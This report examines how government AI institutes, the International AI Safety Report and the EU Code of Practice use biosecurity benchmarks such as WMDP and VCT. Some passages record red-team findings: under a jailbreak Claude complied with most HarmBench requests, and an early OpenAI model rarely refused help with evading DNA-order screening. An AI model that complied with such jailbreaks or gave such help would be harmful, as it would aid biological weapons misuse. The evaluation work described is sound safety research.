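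To test Claude's safeguards, both institutes used requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests with a category for chemical and biological weapons and drugs. Hendrycks, the WMDP paper's senior author, is also an author of HarmBench. The institutes combined the requests with jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals. With one of these jailbreaks, Claude complied with 77.8 percent of UK AISI's selection of requests on an average attempt, and with 97.8 percent in at least one of five attempts. The selection also covered cybercrime and other illegal activities, and UK AISI scored only whether Claude complied, not whether its answers were correct.

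Some jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more compliant. UK AISI checked for this by applying the same jailbreak to harmless science questions from GPQA. Claude's score fell only slightly, from 60.6 to 60.1 percent. Choosing the requests also involves judgement. US AISI and UK AISI noted in their summary of the Claude test, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that what counts as harmful is often subjective and differs between the two countries.

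In the other parts of the tests, the US institute again relied on public benchmarks, such as Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking challenges. UK AISI used more of its own material. Of its 47 cybersecurity challenges, 32 were private, which let it test specific misuse scenarios and made those challenges less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

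After the US institute became CAISI, it published a series of evaluations of Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to do so. Most of the tests concern programming, hacking, science and mathematics:

| Model | Published | Main tests | Hazardous biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, 13 of them on performance | None in the key findings |
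| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | CVE-Bench, Cybench, SWE-Bench Verified, MMLU-Pro, MMMLU, GPQA, SMT 2025, OTIS-AIME 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond, SWE-Bench Verified, PortBench, FrontierScience, GPQA-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2, OTIS-AIME 2025, PUMaC 2024, SMT 2025 | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | As for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with ExploitBench in place of ARC-AGI-2, plus security and safeguard tests | A private test of safeguards |
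| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ExploitBench and a simulated attack on a company network | None |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced the first evaluation, mentions private benchmarks that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. Its key findings cover performance, cost, security, political narratives and adoption, but not biology.

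CAISI tested the next two models on biology only as part of general science tests. It gave Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the GPQA questions, which cover biology, physics and chemistry. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it added FrontierScience, a set of science problems from OpenAI. Doing well on these tests requires some biology, but they do not separately measure knowledge that would help with a weapon.

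CAISI combines its benchmark results into one rating using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

where *θᵢ* is the model's ability and *δⱼ* the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates these values from the results of many models on many tasks, then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro received 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek had an even chance, GPT-5.5's odds would therefore be about 14 to 1, or a 93 percent chance. From such ratings, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. It gave equal weight to five domains, and since hazardous biology is not one of them, the estimate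 does not show how far behind DeepSeek is on that.

The exception in the series is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which includes a private benchmark of "sensitive biological queries" that CAISI wrote itself. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. CAISI used other AI models to judge whether each response fully complied with the request, and counted how many relevant keywords from that question's scoring guide the response contained. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the US models in the comparison, and in more detail, but less often than other Chinese models. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

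CAISI states that this benchmark assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions could look worse than one that knew the right answer but refused to give it. VCT instead measures whether a model knows the answer, and a refusal interferes with that measurement. The GLM-5.2 result is therefore evidence about the model's safeguards, which offer limited protection in an open-weight model because users can remove them.

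The comparison also depended on how CAISI set up the models. It ran the US models with their developers' safeguards, including any subject-specific filters the developers had configured. It ran the open-weight models without extra filters, as anyone who downloaded one could. This is a reasonable way to compare what users would encounter, but some of the difference may come from the filters rather than the models' training.

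Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI jointly evaluated another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. The institutes said that the way the model was hosted had limited which cyber tests they could run.

CAISI's public reports are only part of its work. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed cyber, chemical and biological capability assessments among CAISI's national security evaluations. For this purpose, CAISI leads the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, whose members include the departments of energy, defence and homeland security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. One of its goals is to pass findings to other parts of the government that deal with national security.

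CAISI may therefore have run hazardous-biology benchmarks, possibly including VCT or WMDP, without publishing the results. Security would be a plausible reason, since an attacker could use a public ranking of open-weight models by their usefulness for biological weapons to choose which one to download. But outsiders cannot check a test they do not know about, and NIST's statement that CAISI assesses biological capabilities is not evidence that it uses any particular benchmark.

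### UK AISI and its testing software

UK AISI also lists chemical and biological misuse among the risks it develops and runs evaluations for. It has published a methodology for evaluating how well AI systems work as scientific assistants, which is close to what the US institute was trying to measure with LAB-Bench.

In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), UK AISI tested whether developers can make a protein model safer by removing hazardous material from its training data. Filtering was effective and left the model's other abilities largely intact, but further training could undo the effect. Filtering has a similar purpose to unlearning in the WMDP paper, but it keeps the hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start.

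UK AISI has had a more visible influence through Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations. Inspect handles the routine parts of a test, such as presenting tasks to a model, giving it tools and recording its answers. The US institute adapted two public benchmarks to Inspect for the joint tests, and SecureBio uses it for tests in which models work with biological software. UK AISI also offers a collection of ready-made benchmarks in Inspect's format.

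A benchmark in that collection has working code, but UK AISI has not necessarily used it to assess a new model or judged it a good measure of danger. For example, OpenAI developed the FrontierScience questions, UK AISI hosts a version of the test, and CAISI used that version to evaluate GLM-5.2. Only CAISI's use counts as a government run on the four-level scale. Hosting a benchmark makes such runs easier, and shared code removes some of the small differences in prompts and scoring that can make two results hard to compare.

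### Who builds the tests

The US government also contracts with outside organisations to write new tests. In August 2025, NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) announced agreements with five organisations: SecureBio, the research institute Battelle, the consultancy Deloitte, Frontier Design Group and Signature Science. The agreements have a combined ceiling of $3 million. Their first year ran to August 2026, with options for four more. They set the terms for any orders NIST later places, but do not guarantee any organisation work.

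*Commerce Award*, a record in Federal Compass's database of government contracts, lists an order to SecureBio for $331,800, about 11 percent of the ceiling, that took effect in October 2025. This is probably the contract with CAISI for biology research and development that Mueller and Donoughe mention in SecureBio's review of the year. They also report that SecureBio is taking part in a contract to deliver biology evaluations for the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the rules for general-purpose AI models.

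Before the contract, SecureBio had sent NIST advice on carrying out Executive Order 14110. It later briefed CAISI staff who were working on biology standards. NIST's March 2026 briefing lists SecureBio and Scale AI, which helped to create WMDP, among the organisations whose agreements with CAISI can provide access to private benchmarks. NIST does not say which benchmarks CAISI has obtained through these agreements.

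SecureBio does similar work for AI companies. In April 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, with the company's biological content filters switched off. The model scored 52 percent on VCT and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. The leading model a year earlier, o3, had scored 43.8 percent. GPT-5.5 also scored 64.7 percent on the private Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers work on a few pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse.

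Refusals make some of these comparisons uncertain. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the human pathogen questions, though it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If the questions a model answers are easier than the rest, counting only those will overstate its knowledge. Counting refusals as wrong answers would understate it. Testers need the developer's cooperation to avoid this problem, since ordinary customers cannot switch off the filters. CAISI has similar arrangements with companies, and tested the general capabilities of several US models with some of their safeguards disabled.

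Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio receives government contracts, licence fees from AI companies, and grants. One multi-year grant comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also supported the development of LAB-Bench. They also list grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", which is probably the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI companies founded.

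### Conflicts of interest and scarce expertise

These relationships may create a conflict of interest, because governments want independent evidence about the risks of AI models and SecureBio earns money from companies that make those models. An evaluator that depends on a company for access and future business has a reason to avoid harsh conclusions. SecureBio also gives some developers training data and lists of dangerous topics to filter out of the data they already have. If it later tests one of those developers' models, it is partly judging its own work.

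Some incentives work against the companies, however. An organisation whose mission is to prevent pandemics may be inclined to see danger, and it will attract more funding if others see it too. Officials who take advice on standards from an organisation that also sells tests may also come to prefer the kind of test it sells, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

SecureBio's published results contain no evidence that any of this has distorted its findings, and one recent case, in which it reported an unwelcome result to OpenAI, is evidence against distortion. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of an early version of an OpenAI model with the external biology filters turned off. The model rarely refused requests to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company provided an updated version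 before release, and that version refused every such request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The public learned of the result only about two weeks after the model came out.

The main reply to the conflict-of-interest worry is that few others have the necessary expertise. Writing these questions takes people who have worked with viruses, know which details are dangerous and understand how to test an AI model. For GPT-5.5, in addition to the benchmark tests, three SecureBio specialists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning the model. CAISI has also been trying to hire such people. NIST advertised a job evaluating biological AI models under a special authority for occupations in which it has a "severe shortage of candidates". That phrase describes the legal basis for the hiring procedure, so it is only modest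 evidence of a shortage in this field.

NIST has alternatives to SecureBio. Its agreements include four other organisations, one of which, Signature Science (2025), advertises expertise in both biological and chemical threats. AI companies also use other suppliers. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 includes a simulated laboratory test from another outside group, Sequitur Research, as Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. But these organisations cannot immediately replace a test such as VCT, which has years of published scores and a baseline from practising virologists. Anthropic, for example, has used VCT to show how Claude went from below expert level to well above it within a year. A government that wanted a second opinion could pay another contractor to write a comparable test and check whether it ranks the models in the same order.

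## How does the International AI Safety Report use the benchmarks?

Government institutes run some of these tests, but officials are more likely to come across the results in the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI that governments requested in 2023. The report has cited WMDP and VCT as evidence on biological weapons. Citing a test as evidence is the lowest of the four levels of official use. The biology sections do not name either test, so readers have to look up the reference number in the bibliography to find out which test supports a claim. The same sections do not name LAB-Bench.

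### Who writes the Report

The governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, started the Report in November 2023 to give themselves a shared account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of May 2024, had 75 contributing experts. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, had 96 in January 2025, and the second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 in February 2026.

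Two shorter updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* came out between the full editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The second, a month later, covered safeguards and risk management (Bengio, 2025).

Governments nominate the members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. In the first two editions, the panel included officials or scientists from 30 countries, among them the United States and China. The 2026 list of nominating countries and organisations includes China but not the United States, although Bengio and colleagues do not present the list as complete.

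UK AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the Report's secretariat, and the British government owns the copyright. UK AISI also tests models for chemical and biological misuse, so it helps run the Report while producing some of the evidence in the field. Its role in the Report is administrative, however, and the writers state in every edition that they had full discretion over the content.

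The International AI Safety Report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it. It makes no specific policy recommendations, and the 2026 edition adds that neither the Report nor the panel endorses "any particular policy or regulatory approach". Nominating a panel member therefore does not mean that a country endorses the claims in the biology section or the tests behind them.

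### From WMDP to VCT

The writers relied on WMDP until January 2025 and on VCT from October 2025:

| Edition | Test cited | Claim | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, biology | WMDP | Models can supply knowledge, protocols and troubleshooting advice that people could misuse | Much of this is already public, and evidence that AI adds to it is mixed |
| May 2024, safeguards | WMDP | Unlearning can remove hazardous capabilities | Unlearning often fails to hold and can have side effects |
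| January 2025 | WMDP | GPT-4 answered 60–75 percent of "bioweapons-relevant questions" correctly | Several models did not improve attack plans compared with the internet alone |
| October 2025 | VCT | Models troubleshoot virology protocols better than 94 percent of tested experts | Many studies lack peer review or replication |
| February 2026 | VCT | o3 outperforms 94 percent of experts, and AI offers more help than the internet alone | Larger studies are needed, and making a weapon still takes materials and skill |

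In the interim edition, Bengio gave no WMDP score. He cited the WMDP paper as one of four sources for the general claim about knowledge and protocols, but the paper supports that claim only in part, because the benchmark's multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise a correct fact, not whether it can write a protocol or fix a failing experiment. Overall, he judged that general-purpose AI did not present a clear current threat in biology.

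He also noted that nobody had yet tested how much AI could help with practical laboratory problems compared with an internet search. Experts disagreed about the answer, but they agreed that models able to interpret images would help more. Less than a year later, SecureBio published VCT, which includes many pictures of cells and experiments. VCT answered part of this question by showing that models could pick out good advice, but it did not establish whether people who received the advice would do better in a laboratory.

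The January 2025 edition is the only one to give a WMDP score, and the score is hard to reconcile with its source. Bengio cited the WMDP paper for a GPT-4 score of 60 to 75 percent, but in that paper Li and colleagues reported a higher score, 82.2 percent, on the biology questions. The top of the range is close to the 75.3 percent they reported for Yi-34B, a smaller open model, so the report's writers may have mixed up the two models. They may instead have combined subjects without explaining how.

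The sentence also makes no allowance for guessing. With that correction, the range corresponds to knowing about 47 to 67 percent of the answers.

For newer models, the January Report relied on OpenAI's own tests of o1. In those tests, for example, experts preferred o1's plans to those of people with PhDs 72 percent of the time, and o1 spotted errors in laboratory plans with 73 percent accuracy, up from 57 percent for an earlier model. The error-spotting task resembles LAB-Bench's protocol questions, which OpenAI had rewritten in an open-ended form. The scores may have come from those questions, but the Report cites only OpenAI's documentation and does not mention LAB-Bench.

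Bengio explained that a "lack of standardised benchmarks" limited the comparisons the writers could chart. WMDP was standardised and free to download, but the writers review published results and do not run their own tests. They can use a benchmark to describe the latest models only if someone else has published those models' scores on it. This favours tests for which the builders or the AI companies keep reporting results.

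The International AI Safety Report has not explained why it replaced WMDP with VCT. One likely reason is that WMDP had become too easy. An AI Frontiers article co-written by Hendrycks reported that o1 scored around 87 percent on it, against a human expert baseline of 60 percent. The article also acknowledged that WMDP focuses on theory, so a high score left doubts about whether a model would be useful in practice. It argued that VCT appears to settle those doubts because its questions come from laboratory work. VCT therefore better matched the claims about troubleshooting that the report had been making since 2024.

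### What the 2026 edition draws from VCT

In section 2.1.4 of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite the VCT paper for the 94 percent figure and, with six other sources, for the statement that AI can give instructions, simplify procedures and troubleshoot laboratory errors. They also cite it as evidence that models have some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. The test supports this reasonably well, because SecureBio discarded questions that non-experts could answer with a web search.

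The International AI Safety Report also cites VCT, alongside two company documents, for the claim that AI may offer "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone", and adds that larger studies are needed to confirm this. VCT alone cannot establish the claim, because SecureBio compared models with virologists rather than running an uplift study, which would measure the assistance directly. The virologists could use the internet and still did worse than o3, which suggests that the model had answers that are hard to find by searching. But VCT did not measure how much anyone gained from those answers, and its questions leave out the most hazardous virology.

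The International AI Safety Report also describes the tests in stronger terms than SecureBio does. The section's key points give the 94 percent figure as an example of AI matching experts on benchmarks of "knowledge relevant for biological weapons development". SecureBio describes VCT as a test of whether a model can give ordinary skilled help. Both descriptions are accurate, but the key points mention only the relevance to weapons.

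A chart in the same section shows how the best models have done over time on several tests that resemble steps in making a weapon. Bengio and colleagues took the scores from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and expressed each as a percentage of the experts' score, so a model at 100 equals the experts. This puts different tests on one scale but hides how hard each test is.

Published results, which are not necessarily those in the chart, show the effect:

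| Test | Model's score | Experts' score | Model as a percentage of experts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (o3) | 43.8 | 22.1 | 198 | 452 |
| WMDP (o1) | 87 | 60 | 145 | 167 |
| LAB-Bench protocol questions (o3) | 78 | 79 | 99 | 127 |
| BioLP-bench (o4-mini) | 34 | 38 | 89 | 263 |

The figures for the last three tests come from AI Frontiers. BioLP-bench is another test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. On this scale, o3 looks twice as good on VCT as on the protocol questions, although it answered far more of the protocol questions correctly. Its VCT result is high mainly because the experts scored low on that test.

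### Where the 94 percent comes from

Each virologist answered only questions matched to their own expertise, and AI Frontiers adds that they had not helped to write or review those questions. SecureBio then compared each virologist with the model on that person's own set. Write *hᵢ* for the score of virologist *i*, *mᵢ* for the model's score on the same questions and *n* for the number of virologists. The share that the model outperformed is

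*P* = (number of virologists for whom *mᵢ* > *hᵢ*) / *n*

Suppose an influenza specialist answers 5 of 20 questions correctly and the model answers 9 of the same 20. The model has outperformed that virologist. If it does the same against 47 of 50 virologists, it has outperformed 94 percent of them.

The percentage of virologists whom o3 outscored depends on how their scores are spread, so it cannot be worked out from the two averages, 22.1 percent for the virologists and 43.8 percent for o3. If every virologist had scored exactly 22.1 percent, o3 would have outscored them all. If one in ten had scored 60 percent and the rest about 18, the average would have been the same, but o3 would have outscored only 90 percent of them. The percentage also does not show how large o3's lead was.

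Luck also affects the result, because each virologist answers only part of the test. If every virologist would get 22.1 percent right in the long run, and a model would get 43.8 percent, the model would beat only about 91 percent of them on sets of 20 questions and tie with about 4 percent. The set size is invented, but the effect would be similar for any short set. The few virologists who matched or beat o3 were therefore not necessarily better than it.

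This also means small differences in the figure are unimportant. AI Frontiers put o3 in the 95th percentile, a difference that may come from rounding or a different treatment of ties. It placed older models lower: 89th for o1, 75th for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 67th for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 53rd for GPT-4o.

### How the figure changed as others repeated it

The number stayed nearly the same from one document to the next, but the description of what it measured became shorter:

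| Where | Comparison group | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, April 2025 | Virologists who took the test, with internet access, each in their own specialty | o3 | Questions about problems in virology experiments |
| AI Frontiers, April 2025 | Experts answering questions in their sub-fields that they had not written or reviewed | o3, in the 95th percentile | The same questions |
| October 2025 update | "94% of tested subject experts" | "Current language models" | Troubleshooting virology lab protocols |
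| February 2026, main text | "94% of domain experts" | OpenAI's o3 | Troubleshooting virology lab protocols |
| February 2026, key points | "94% of domain experts" | "A recent model" | Troubleshooting virology lab protocols |

The most important omission is the scores, which appear in neither the October 2025 update nor the biology section of the 2026 edition. o3 got more than half of the questions wrong and the virologists got more than three-quarters wrong, partly because SecureBio's marking is strict. Someone who reads only that a model outperformed 94 percent of experts will probably assume that the experts did well and the model did even better.

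Both editions also describe the task as troubleshooting protocols, when the models and virologists answered written questions about troubleshooting. Nobody corrected a real experiment.

Between October and February, the International AI Safety Report dropped the word "tested" from its claim about virologists. The claim now appears to cover virologists in general, rather than only those who took the test. SecureBio did not draw a random sample of the profession, and it recruited many of its virologists at one scientific meeting.

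Some of the omissions make o3's result sound weaker than it was, because the virologists were answering questions in their own specialties and could search the internet. The 2026 report also corrects a vague point by naming the model. The October 2025 version had attributed the result to "current language models", but in the published results only o3 had reached that level, and GPT-4o had beaten barely half of the experts.

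In April 2026, two months after the report's second full edition, GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert who had taken VCT. The 94 percent figure is for a model from a year earlier and is now out of date.

The test has also changed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which covers a new language model, describes VCT as having 279 questions, 172 of which require images. At launch it had 322, of which 221 had images. SecureBio must have done more than delete questions, because the number without images rose from 101 to 107. A score on the current version is therefore not strictly comparable with o3's 43.8 percent.

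Beam's developers used only the questions without images and compared their model's score with an expert score of 21.1 percent on those questions. They warn that their results do not apply to the full test. They also explain that VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Bengio and colleagues could have included the main qualifications in a few sentences.

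### What a place in the Report confers

A benchmark does not have to pass any technical check to appear in the Report. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 edition as a synthesis of existing research. Outside specialists review early drafts, and then the government panel, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft. Reviewers can catch a misleading sentence or a missing study, but the process does not involve rerunning a test, checking its answer key or asking whether it measures what its builders intended.

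The International AI Safety Report cites both WMDP and VCT as preprints, papers released before peer review. The October 2025 update warned that many studies of biological risk had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated. The biology section of the 2026 edition has no such warning, but it discusses in detail why weapons risk is hard to measure, so it does not present the evidence as settled.

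Even so, a result gains authority when it appears in the Report. In their foreword to the January 2025 edition, the French and British ministers for AI called the Report "a global reference point". In the 2026 edition, the British minister, Kanishka Narayan, described it as "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders". Forewords tend to be complimentary, but these show that governments present the Report as a common basis for decisions. An official who needs a fact about AI and biology can cite the Report without reading the VCT paper, and the fact will appear to come from a hundred experts and some thirty countries instead of from the nine people who wrote the paper.

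The reference lists also put an asterisk next to less independent sources, which are anything an AI company published and preprints for which at least half of the authors work for AI companies. WMDP and VCT have no asterisk. Five of the seven sources for the 2026 statement about instructions and troubleshooting have one. The other two are the VCT paper and a study by Lennart Justen, who is also one of VCT's authors, so the evidence from outside the companies is less varied than it looks.

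The asterisk also reflects only who wrote a paper, not who pays the organisation behind it. Scale AI helped to lead the work on WMDP, and SecureBio licenses tests to leading AI companies, but neither fact would give a paper an asterisk under the rule. A paper without an asterisk may therefore still have a commercial connection, though that does not make its results wrong.

Some of the benchmarks' builders also had a role in the Report. Bengio thanked Hendrycks, the senior author of the WMDP paper, in the interim edition. Hendrycks and two other VCT authors, Jasper Götting and Seth Donoughe (the paper's first and last authors), informally reviewed the 2026 edition. The acknowledgements do not list which sections they read.

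Asking a study's authors whether a summary of their work is accurate is normal, and few other people know these tests as well. The reviewers also had no control over the text. But people who built a test may be slow to object when a summary makes its results sound more general than they are. If any of the three read the sentence about 94 percent of "domain experts", they either did not object or did not persuade the writers to change it.

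Sceptics had at least as much access. The Report cites *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* for the view that novices would still face serious obstacles and that earlier studies of AI's help had small or unrepresentative samples. Three of the paper's authors, Stephen Casper, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, belong to the Report's writing group, which gave them a more direct role than the informal reviewers had. This may be one reason the biology section follows its strongest claims with doubts about what they mean in practice.

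In his foreword to the Report's 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote that global frameworks for managing AI risk were still immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

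## Does the EU Code of Practice require any particular benchmark?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models does not require LAB-Bench or any other particular benchmark. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025, and AI companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Code does not cite WMDP or VCT, although the International AI Safety Report cites both and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, helped write the Code. Companies that sign the Code must evaluate their models for biological risk. The Code excuses a company from some duties, including independent testing, if a new model scores no higher than an older one on suitable benchmarks.

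### From the AI Act to the Code

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market, for example through harm to public health or security.

Under Article 51, a model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The assessment must use appropriate technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also place a model in the category using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmarks. The law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a model can fall under the strictest rules before anyone has tested its knowledge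 of biology.

Article 55 requires the providers of these models, the companies that put them on the market, to evaluate each model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not list the protocols. Article 56 leaves such details to codes of practice.

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office drafted the Code, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each from industry, academia and civil society. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still meet its obligations under Article 55 in some other way. Signing does not conclusively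 prove compliance.

The obligations took effect on August 2, 2025. The Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. In a statement that accompanies the text in the institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 providers would be affected, and gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models covered.

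### No named biosecurity benchmark

The rules on biological risk are in the Code's final chapter on safety, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. It contains no named biosecurity benchmark. The safety section of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, contains none either. Both texts mention benchmarks only as a type of test, and the final chapter and the Act give that type of test several uses:

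| Provision | Use |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 and Annex XIII | Deciding whether a model has systemic risk |
| Code, Measure 1.2 | Quick checks during a model's development and use, for which automated tests are the example given |
| Code, Measure 3.2 | One of several possible methods in a full evaluation |
| Code, Appendix 2 | Comparing a new model with an older one |

The Code therefore does not use WMDP, LAB-Bench or VCT at any level of the four-level scale. The AI Office may still run similar tests, since SecureBio is taking part in a contract to deliver biology evaluations to the office.

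The drafters were more willing to name outside documents on cybersecurity. In the second draft, they asked companies to protect their models in line with the "RAND SL3 benchmark", which is a level of security defined by the research organisation RAND rather than a test of a model, and with standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization. The final chapter still cites RAND's report on securing model weights as an example of relevant guidance. The drafters could cite established standards for cybersecurity, but for biological evaluation they would have had to choose among popular tests.

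*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) also sets out general principles that weigh against choosing a particular benchmark. It calls for measures that companies cannot easily circumvent, and suggests avoiding "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". It also calls for the Code to remain suitable for future models, partly by referring to sources that others keep up to date, such as consensus standards and AI Office guidance.

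A benchmark named in the Code might have become outdated quickly. The chairs recommended that the Commission review the Code regularly, for example every two years, but GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert on VCT within about a year of the test's release. If the drafters had set a VCT score as a warning level, the leading models might have passed it well before the first review.

Two companies can meet the same obligation with different tests, which makes their results hard to compare. The second draft would have had companies define levels of risk "on a fixed and comparable scale" where possible, but in the final chapter the levels only have to be measurable.

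### What the Code requires instead

Every company that signs the Code has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". President Biden's 2023 executive order used similar wording but referred to non-experts. The Code also covers significantly increasing the impact an attacker could achieve, so help for a trained virologist counts too.

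For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A company can use a different kind of criterion only for other risks, and only if tiers are unsuitable. It therefore needs a way to measure biological capability. It could base a tier on novices' success at a laboratory task or on a VCT score, as long as it can justify the choice to the AI Office.

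The evaluations must also be "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that providers accept as the best available, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, which "goes beyond best practice". A benchmark that most companies report therefore does not necessarily qualify.

The second draft defined a state-of-the-art method more specifically, as one that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators, and it explicitly listed saturated benchmarks as an example of methods that did not qualify. The drafters also proposed numerical targets. For example, 80 percent of the evaluations behind a model's highest risk tier would have had to be state of the art, and independent or repeat testing would have had to reproduce half of them. The drafters dropped the targets in the third draft, and the final text does not explicitly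 exclude saturated benchmarks.

This probably makes little difference to WMDP. Leading models had already passed its expert baseline, so a company would struggle to present it as being at the forefront of research. But the AI Office would now have to argue this from a general definition, whereas it could have pointed to a direct answer in the second draft.

Appendix 3 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. The last column of the table below applies them to VCT, which the drafters did not discuss.

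| Requirement | Meaning | What a company using VCT might have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the test itself and free of flaws in method | Margins of error, repeated runs, and evidence that the model did not train on the questions |
| External validity | The result can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | An account of how answering written questions differs from helping someone in a laboratory |
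| Reproducibility | Others obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | A repeat of the test by a third party, or secure access to the code and enough of the questions for the AI Office |

The evidence that Samwald and colleagues suggest for external validity is modest, although this sounds like the most demanding requirement because it concerns what a score means in the real world. The suggested evidence includes documenting how the test differs from reality. A company could thoroughly describe how VCT differs from laboratory work without knowing how much those differences matter.

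The company must also bring out the model's full ability, which the Code calls elicitation. At a minimum, testers have to match what a relevant attacker could do, for example by giving the model tools or training it further. If an attacker would have tools, running a question set once without them would not be enough. Testers also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough staff to find refusals that artificially lower a score, as they did when SecureBio tested Anthropic's Opus 4.

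A company could not rely on a benchmark alone, because Measure 3.2 also calls for open-ended testing, in which testers look for abilities that nobody thought to include in a question set. Automated tests that need few resources play a larger role between full evaluations. Companies run them at set points as a model develops, and a worrying result can lead to a deeper assessment. NIST gave WMDP a similar role in the first draft of its guidelines.

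Companies send the results to the AI Office in a report on each model. They must explain how they scored each relevant evaluation, compare the results with human baselines where these exist, and include at least five random samples of questions and answers. The AI Office would therefore receive some confidential questions from private tests, but the company can leave them out of any public summary.

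Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. They need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. They must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. SecureBio earns licence fees from AI companies, so the AI Office might have to decide how much income from one company counts as dependence. Payment alone probably does not count as dependence, because Samwald and colleagues refer elsewhere to companies procuring independent evaluators.

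A company can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody suitable, for instance after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It then has to account for the additional uncertainty from the missing evaluation. In biology, where few people can do this work, companies might use this exception often. The other exception depends on benchmark scores.

### The "similarly safe" rule

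Outside evaluators are also unnecessary if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes this judgement separately for each risk. To serve as a safe reference model for biological risk, an older model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
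2. The company knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise.
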